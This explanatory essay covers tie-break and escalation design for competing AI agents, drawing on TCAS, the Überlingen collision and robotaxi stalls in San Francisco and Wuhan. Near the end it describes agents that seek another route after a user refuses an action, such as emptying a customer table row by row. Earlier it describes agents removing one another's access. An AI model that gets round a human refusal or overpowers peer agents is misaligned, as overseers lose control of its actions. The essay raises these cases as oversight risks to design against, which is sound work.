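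An arbiter can use evidence to settle a dispute, but only if that evidence doesn't depend on what the parties tell it. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose well about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. An arbiter on the cluster should run the disputed test itself instead of relying on the agents' descriptions.

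The arbiter also needs the power to enforce its decisions. Anthropic had groups of agents build a game and found that instructing them in the prompt to take assignments from one agent, the "CEO", made little difference to the outcome. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose* suggests that this CEO could not cancel work or control budgets. If the arbiter rules against a release, the publishing software should block it, whether or not the deployment agent accepts the ruling.

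### The same rules on the cluster

The eight rules give very different results in two disputes. In one, all three agents want the test environment at 2 a.m. In the other, the security agent reports a vulnerability in a release that the other two want to publish.

| Rule | Test environment at 2 a.m. | Release with a reported hole |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority, deployment agent first | The deployment agent gets it every night | The release goes out |
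| Lottery | Each agent has a one-in-three chance | The release goes out two times in three, because two of the three agents want it published |
| Rotation | Each agent gets it every third night | The release goes out on the deployment agent's turn |
| Auction | The highest bidder gets it | The release goes out if the others outbid the security agent |
| Majority override | Two agents can shut out the third every night | The release goes out by two votes to one |
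| Timeout to yes | All three requests may succeed, and the agents spoil one another's tests | The release goes out after a delay |
| Timeout to no | The environment stays empty | The release waits, even if the report is wrong |
| Outside arbiter | The most urgent test goes first, after a delay | The result depends on what the arbiter finds |

Rotation suits the test environment best, because every agent gets a turn and a program can run the rotation without judging the agents' reasons. An agent that doesn't need its turn can pass, and the designer can let an urgent security test go first.

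In the release dispute, only an arbiter can find out whether the security hole exists. Until the arbiter does, the safest rule is to keep the last approved version running. If that version has a dangerous hole of its own, the agents can use a temporary measure they approved in advance, as they would when a vote is missing. Putting the security agent first in a fixed order would also block the release, but a mistaken objection would then block it permanently.

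The choice among the three languages in Anthropic's experiment was mostly a matter of preference, so a lottery would have been safe if the users had agreed to it. It would have been simpler still for the shared machine to require each agent to register its task before starting work. The second agent to arrive would then have discovered the conflict and could have asked its user what to do. The agents also shouldn't have been able to remove one another's access, since a tie-break can't hold if the loser can overturn it by force.

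### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

Airliners have used an automatic tie-break since 1990. TCAS II, the more advanced version of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, warns pilots when another aircraft is dangerously close and tells them whether to climb or descend. If both aircraft climb or both descend, they may still collide, so their computers must choose opposite directions within seconds.

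An official guide from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes how they do it:

1. Each computer tracks the other aircraft and estimates how soon the two will be closest.
2. When a computer identifies a threat, it checks whether the other aircraft has already announced a direction. If it has, the computer normally chooses the opposite one.
3. If it hasn't, the computer chooses a direction based on the aircraft's positions and movements. It then sends a message, repeated every second, that restricts the other aircraft to the opposite direction.
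4. Occasionally both computers choose at the same moment and pick the same direction. The aircraft whose transponder has the higher identification number, called its Mode S address, then reverses its choice.

If both aircraft reversed in step 4, they would again be going the same way and might keep changing together, like the two copies of a model that kept picking the same ball. Requiring only one to yield ends the conflict immediately. The FAA adds that the aircraft with the lower number can later reverse both aircraft's directions if the situation changes, but only once per encounter, which also keeps them from switching back and forth.

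The rule avoids all four faults of an unsafe tie-break. The number has nothing to do with how urgent or forceful either crew is, and neither crew can change it to win the dispute. The computers can revise their choice. Most importantly, climbing while the other aircraft descends is normally as safe as the reverse, so the tie-break doesn't overrule anyone's safety objection. The aircraft with the higher number always yields, but it loses almost nothing. On the cluster, the same fixed priority would be unfair, because the agent that always yielded might never get the test environment.

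Developers tested TCAS in millions of computer simulations and then on airline flights. According to the FAA, safety studies found that TCAS reduces near-collisions by more than 90 percent, though it would cause a few itself. It depends on accurate altitude reports and on pilots responding as its designers expected.

### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were flying towards the same point over southern Germany at the same altitude. The German accident bureau (BFU) reconstructed the events in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Forty-three seconds before the collision, the air traffic controller, who had noticed the danger late, told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the jets' automatic collision avoidance systems (TCAS) issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

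The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend and continued to follow the controller, although the copilot questioned this twice. The controller repeated the order to descend. The aircraft collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

Each crew followed the rule it had learned for resolving a contradiction between TCAS and a controller, but the two rules were different. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, while the Boeing's operator taught its pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* concludes that the collision wouldn't have happened if both crews had followed TCAS.

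The controller didn't know that TCAS had intervened because the system couldn't alert him automatically. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio 23 seconds after the TCAS instruction, but other transmissions obscured part of the message. He was also working alone at two screens, with a visual warning system switched off for maintenance. A controller at a neighbouring centre saw the danger but couldn't reach him by telephone.

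There had been a warning the year before, in January 2001, when a controller in Japan confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. The 747's TCAS issued a climb instruction, but the crew kept descending. A nearby DC-10 was also descending, following its own TCAS. The pilots saw each other and avoided a collision, but the 747's sudden manoeuvre seriously injured nine people.

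In October 2002, the BFU recommended that international rules require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller says. The council of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, adopted stronger procedures in March 2003, which took effect that November. The current version, in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to respond to TCAS at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

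Under this rule, the controller's instructions take precedence until TCAS tells a pilot to manoeuvre, as an issue of the *ACAS II Bulletin* explains. According to the FAA's guide, the controller becomes responsible again for keeping the aircraft apart once, for example, the pilot has returned to the assigned altitude. Some other alarms take priority over TCAS. For example, a warning that the aircraft is about to hit the ground silences TCAS's spoken instructions.

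A clear rule doesn't guarantee obedience. ICAO notes that pilots still sometimes ignore TCAS or do the opposite of what it advises. After Überlingen, engineers changed the software to better detect when one aircraft was moving against its instructions and to reverse the instructions given to the other. A tie-break for software agents likewise has to stay safe when one of them disobeys.

TCAS instructions take priority over the controller's because they come when only seconds are left, too few for anyone to investigate. Most disputes on the cluster can wait while a human looks at the evidence, so the collision doesn't show that automatic rules should generally override people.

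Every agent in the cluster needs to follow the same order of authority. Suppose the publishing software blocks a release because of an open objection, and an engineer tells the deployment agent to install it by hand. The cost agent sees that the release is blocked and shuts down the extra machines it needs. The service then fails, although each agent obeyed an instruction it had reason to trust. A designer can prevent this by requiring the engineer to overrule the objection in the publishing software, which records the decision and notifies all three agents before anything changes.

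## Handing a stalled decision to a human

A human can settle disputes that no automatic tie-break should, such as whether a reported security hole is real. But a person can handle only a few requests at a time, so agents that call one in may stay stalled, waiting for the person's attention as they would wait for a lock.

Suppose two people oversee the agents on the cluster. Ana, the release manager, must agree before the deployment agent gives up the test environment. Ben, the head of security, must sign the security agent's verdicts. The deployment agent has asked for a verdict and the security agent has asked for the environment, so each agent's request to the other is waiting in a person's queue:

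| | First in the queue | Second in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | A release form, which she can't finish until Ben signs the verdict | The security agent's request for the test environment |
| Ben | An incident report, which he can't finish until a scan has run in the test environment | The deployment agent's request for a signed verdict |

If Ana and Ben each finish one item before starting the next, neither will ever reach the second item. To the agents, both people just look busy. Ana can break the deadlock by setting the form aside and handing over the environment. The scan then runs, Ben finishes his report and signs the verdict, and Ana can complete the form. Queue software should let people set aside an item that is waiting for somebody else and show them which later items it depends on.

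### The San Francisco blackout

Human help can also fail when too many requests arrive at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage also caused a spike in requests, and the resulting backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion.

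Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, and the city described its side in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Signals begin to fail, but Waymo's cars have few problems for several hours |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual level, and answers slow down |
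| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up efforts to park its cars or recall them |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | Reports of stuck cars reach their peak |

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car, and after over 96% of these the car drove on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The SFCTA, the county's transport authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that must be a count of stops.

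The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its response to hotline calls. A backup contact is of little use if the event that overloads the main channel also overloads the backup.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated, and said he was speculating, about the causes before Waymo had explained them. The power cut might have stopped the cars from contacting anyone. The cars might have rejected the advice they received, since they can overrule remote workers. Or Waymo might have lacked a good way to sort and assign requests when too many came in, which could make delays compound. Smith also saw in pictures of the scene that some robotaxis were blocking others.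 He inferred that clearing the jam might have required freeing particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car separately.

Waymo's account supports the idea of an overload, but leaves out the order in which its staff answered requests and whether its cars blocked one another. At the March hearing, Waymo said it was creating a way to prioritise operational problems, which fits Smith's third explanation but doesn't confirm it. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars.

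### How fast a backlog grows

Waymo hasn't published how many requests it received, but a made-up example shows how quickly a backlog can grow. Suppose 30 requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer 20. The queue grows by 10 a minute, so 300 requests are waiting after half an hour. If the staff answer them in order, the newest request will wait 300 ÷ 20 = 15 minutes.

The backlog also outlasts the surge. If the rate of new requests then falls to 10 a minute, the staff need another half hour to clear the 300 waiting requests. This may be one reason reports of stuck cars peaked after Waymo had suspended rides.

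Stopped cars can also block others, which leads to more requests. Suppose every 50 waiting cars cause one extra request a minute. The queue then reaches about 410 after half an hour instead of 300, and about 1,160 after an hour instead of 600.

Planning for average demand doesn't protect against this. Waymo says in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that it has about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, and plans staffing by city, time of day and expected mileage. Suppose requests normally average 10 a minute and the staff can answer 20 a minute. If the cars' problems are independent, more than 20 requests will arrive in about 0.16% of minutes, or roughly twice a day, and the staff will usually catch up within a minute.

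In a blackout, however, hundreds of cars have the same problem at once. If 600 cars each request help once every 20 minutes, that is 30 requests a minute. One five-hour blackout a year would raise the yearly average by only about 0.1%, so someone looking at the average would have almost no warning of it. The same thing can happen with agents on a cluster when a shared password expires and forty of them ask one engineer what to do.

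### Which requests to answer first

When one request holds up several agents, answering it early can save a lot of time. Suppose an engineer has ten requests that each take three minutes to answer. The first nine each hold up one agent, but the tenth holds up nine. Answering the tenth first frees those nine agents after three minutes instead of thirty.

| Order | Time until the tenth request is answered | Total waiting time of all 18 agents |
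|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 30 minutes | 405 minutes |
| Tenth request first | 3 minutes | 189 minutes |

A program can count the agents held up by each request by following the arrows in the wait-for graph. It shouldn't ask the agents, because they would have a reason to exaggerate. Requests also need to move up the queue as they age, or one that holds up a single agent could wait forever. A request involving immediate danger, such as a car blocking an ambulance, should come first.

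The software should also remove requests that no longer need an answer. Waymo says in its letter that its cars resolve the vast majority of their own requests before a worker replies. If workers still had to open those requests, they would lose time during a surge.

### Reducing the number of questions

Hiring enough people for the worst hour of the year would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. Waymo instead announced that it can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context and should reduce their requests for confirmation. It also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. In the password example, the software could similarly group the forty requests so that the engineer answers once.

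Another robotaxi company, Zoox, wrote to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote workers are and will reduce the number of available cars if necessary. A cluster could similarly start fewer agents when the queue for human decisions gets too long.

Asking fewer questions can also lead to more mistakes. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a recall that Waymo issued in November 2026 over the way its cars handled closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct the traffic. Police also directed traffic by hand during the blackout, and a car that confidently applies the four-way-stop rule might miss an officer's signal, though the recall doesn't show that the blackout fix caused these problems.

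Asking a human isn't always safe. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

### What regulators did

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026, though work on them began well before the blackout. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. Regulators can now limit the size of a fleet; before, they could only suspend or revoke a company's permit.

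A quick answer on the telephone doesn't guarantee that the car will move. The new reporting rules also don't cover every stop. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that companies must report when a car stops in an active lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. More than 96% of the stops in the blackout ended with the car driving on, so companies wouldn't have to report those stops, however long the cars blocked the road. The Public Utilities Commission separately collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo treats its regular reports of these as confidential.

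Outsiders also can't check whether companies have enough staff. Markey asked seven companies how often remote workers help their cars, and all seven refused to say. He then asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Engineers often make a system stop when it is unsure, assuming that a stopped system can't do harm. That assumption holds for a routine software release, because customers can keep using the old version, but not for a car in a junction, where stopping can block an ambulance.

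Standards for driverless cars use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip, typically by pulling off to the side of the road. Smith has argued for several years that the definition needs a minimum standard that a stop must meet to qualify. Under the industry's levels of automation, a level 4 car has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, whereas a level 3 car can rely on a person to take over. Smith thinks a car should arguably count as level 3 if it waits for remote help in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't stop.

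A strict floor would need an exception for a car that physically can't pull over, for example because its steering has failed. California's new rules treat that case separately, requiring companies to describe how their cars reach a minimal risk condition and how they make a controlled stop when a system failure prevents them from reaching one.

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, according to Reuters (2026). The police blamed a "system failure". A Chinese press account, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk" strategy that made them stop where they were. It also reports several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Baidu still hadn't disclosed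 the exact cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

If the press account is right, more remote staff wouldn't have helped, because the cars couldn't contact them. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that the "safe stop" might not have allowed for many cars stopping together. Drivers can usually get round one car stopped in a lane, but a hundred stopped cars can close several main roads. A designer should therefore check what happens if every agent uses its fallback at once.

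China reportedly stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles in April, and *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that authorisations resumed in July. A draft national standard completed in June would require a car to handle lost communications or failed remote assistance with its own onboard systems.

A stalled agent can also lose the ability to recover on its own while it waits. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* describes a traffic jam after a fireworks display in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. Some of the stranded cars ran out of charge and became obstructions that had to be towed.

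On the cluster, the right fallback also depends on what happens while an action is on hold:

| What is on hold | Harm while it waits | Safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| A routine release | Customers get new features later | Keep the last approved version |
| A patch for a hole that attackers are using | The attacks continue | Take the affected page offline, under an approval given in advance |
| A half-finished database change | The service may not be able to read its own data | Reverse the change or complete it, whichever tests have shown to be safe |
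| A robotaxi waiting at a dark junction | It may block traffic and emergency crews | Clear the junction if it is safe to do so, then pull over |

For the database change, the agent should ask its questions before it starts, while stopping is still harmless.

### What an escalation should contain

An escalation is a request for a human to take over a decision. The person who receives it may know nothing about the dispute and have only a few minutes, so it has to contain everything needed for the decision. For a disputed release, it might look like this:

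| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Whether to publish version 3 of the release |
| Objection and evidence | Security agent: the new login page exposes passwords; a test that reproduces the fault is attached |
| Case for going ahead | Deployment agent: version 3 also fixes a fault that makes some payments fail |
| Options | Keep version 2; publish version 3 without the new login page; publish all of version 3 |
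| What can't be undone | The deployment agent can withdraw version 3 in a minute, but can't recover leaked passwords |
| Who is waiting | The deployment agent and the documentation agent |
| If nobody answers | Version 2 stays live, and the request goes to the on-call engineer at 3 p.m. |

Each agent should write its own part of the message to the human, and software should put the parts together. If the deployment agent summarised the security agent's objection, it could make a serious fault sound minor. Separate accounts matter most when two reviewers contradict each other, because the human has to compare their reasons.

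*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends several of the same elements, including a plain description of the action, a note on whether it can be reversed, and a choice to approve, reject or modify it. It also recommends that the agent pause if the user doesn't reply, and that the user be told this in advance. Pausing is a good default for a release but would be the wrong one for a car in a junction.

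Even a complete description of the next action may not be enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie outside the action itself. For example, an agent might copy customer records into an empty folder and later ask to share that folder with a supplier. The request sounds harmless unless it also mentions the customer records.

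The human also needs the power to carry out the decision. During the blackout, emergency crews had to move some cars by hand. Waymo has a tool that lets a remote worker prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company said in February 2026 that nobody had used it outside training.

### When the human becomes an automatic yes

A busy reviewer can keep the queue short by approving requests without reading them. Suppose 30 requests arrive each hour and an engineer has time to read 20. If she approves the other ten unread, just as a timeout that approves unanswered requests would, the queue stays empty and the system seems to work well. But if she catches 70% of the bad requests she reads, she catches only 47% of all bad requests.

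Recent studies suggest that people can become less careful when reviewing AI agents' requests. Software practitioners who took part in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that their attention slipped over time. They approved familiar prompts without much thought and, when short of time, sometimes didn't check a request at all. A system that learns from past approvals could treat approvals given out of fatigue as evidence of trust, and ask for even less review.

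*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user what the action would do (some reports fell into both groups). For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script may also be approving code hidden in the script. These reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

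Reviewers would benefit from clearer prompts, but they also need fewer. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a filter that blocks forbidden actions, automatically approves low-risk ones and sends only the rest to a human. The filter sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. A sorting error can let a dangerous action through without anyone seeing it, so the filter needs to be tested as carefully as any other review step.

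Running an agent in an isolated sandbox also makes many approvals unnecessary. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing reduced the number of prompts in its coding tool by 84%. For an engineer who received 200 prompts a day and spent two minutes on each, that reduction would cut the time spent on approvals from nearly seven hours a day to about one. Skipping these approvals is safe only if the sandbox's limits are set correctly.

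A human's refusal also has to cover the result, not just one way of reaching it. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way to proceed when a user denies a request. If Ana refuses to let an agent delete a table of customer records, the agent might empty the table row by row instead. The software should record what she wanted to prevent and check later actions against it.

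*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests monitoring whether a reviewer disagrees with the agents less often over time, and moving people between tasks to limit fatigue. Disagreement may also fall because the agents are making fewer mistakes, so an operator can check whether the reviewer still catches mistakes by occasionally inserting requests with known faults. If Ana approves 12 of 20 such requests, she probably has too many requests to read carefully. The software must not carry out these test requests, even if she approves them.
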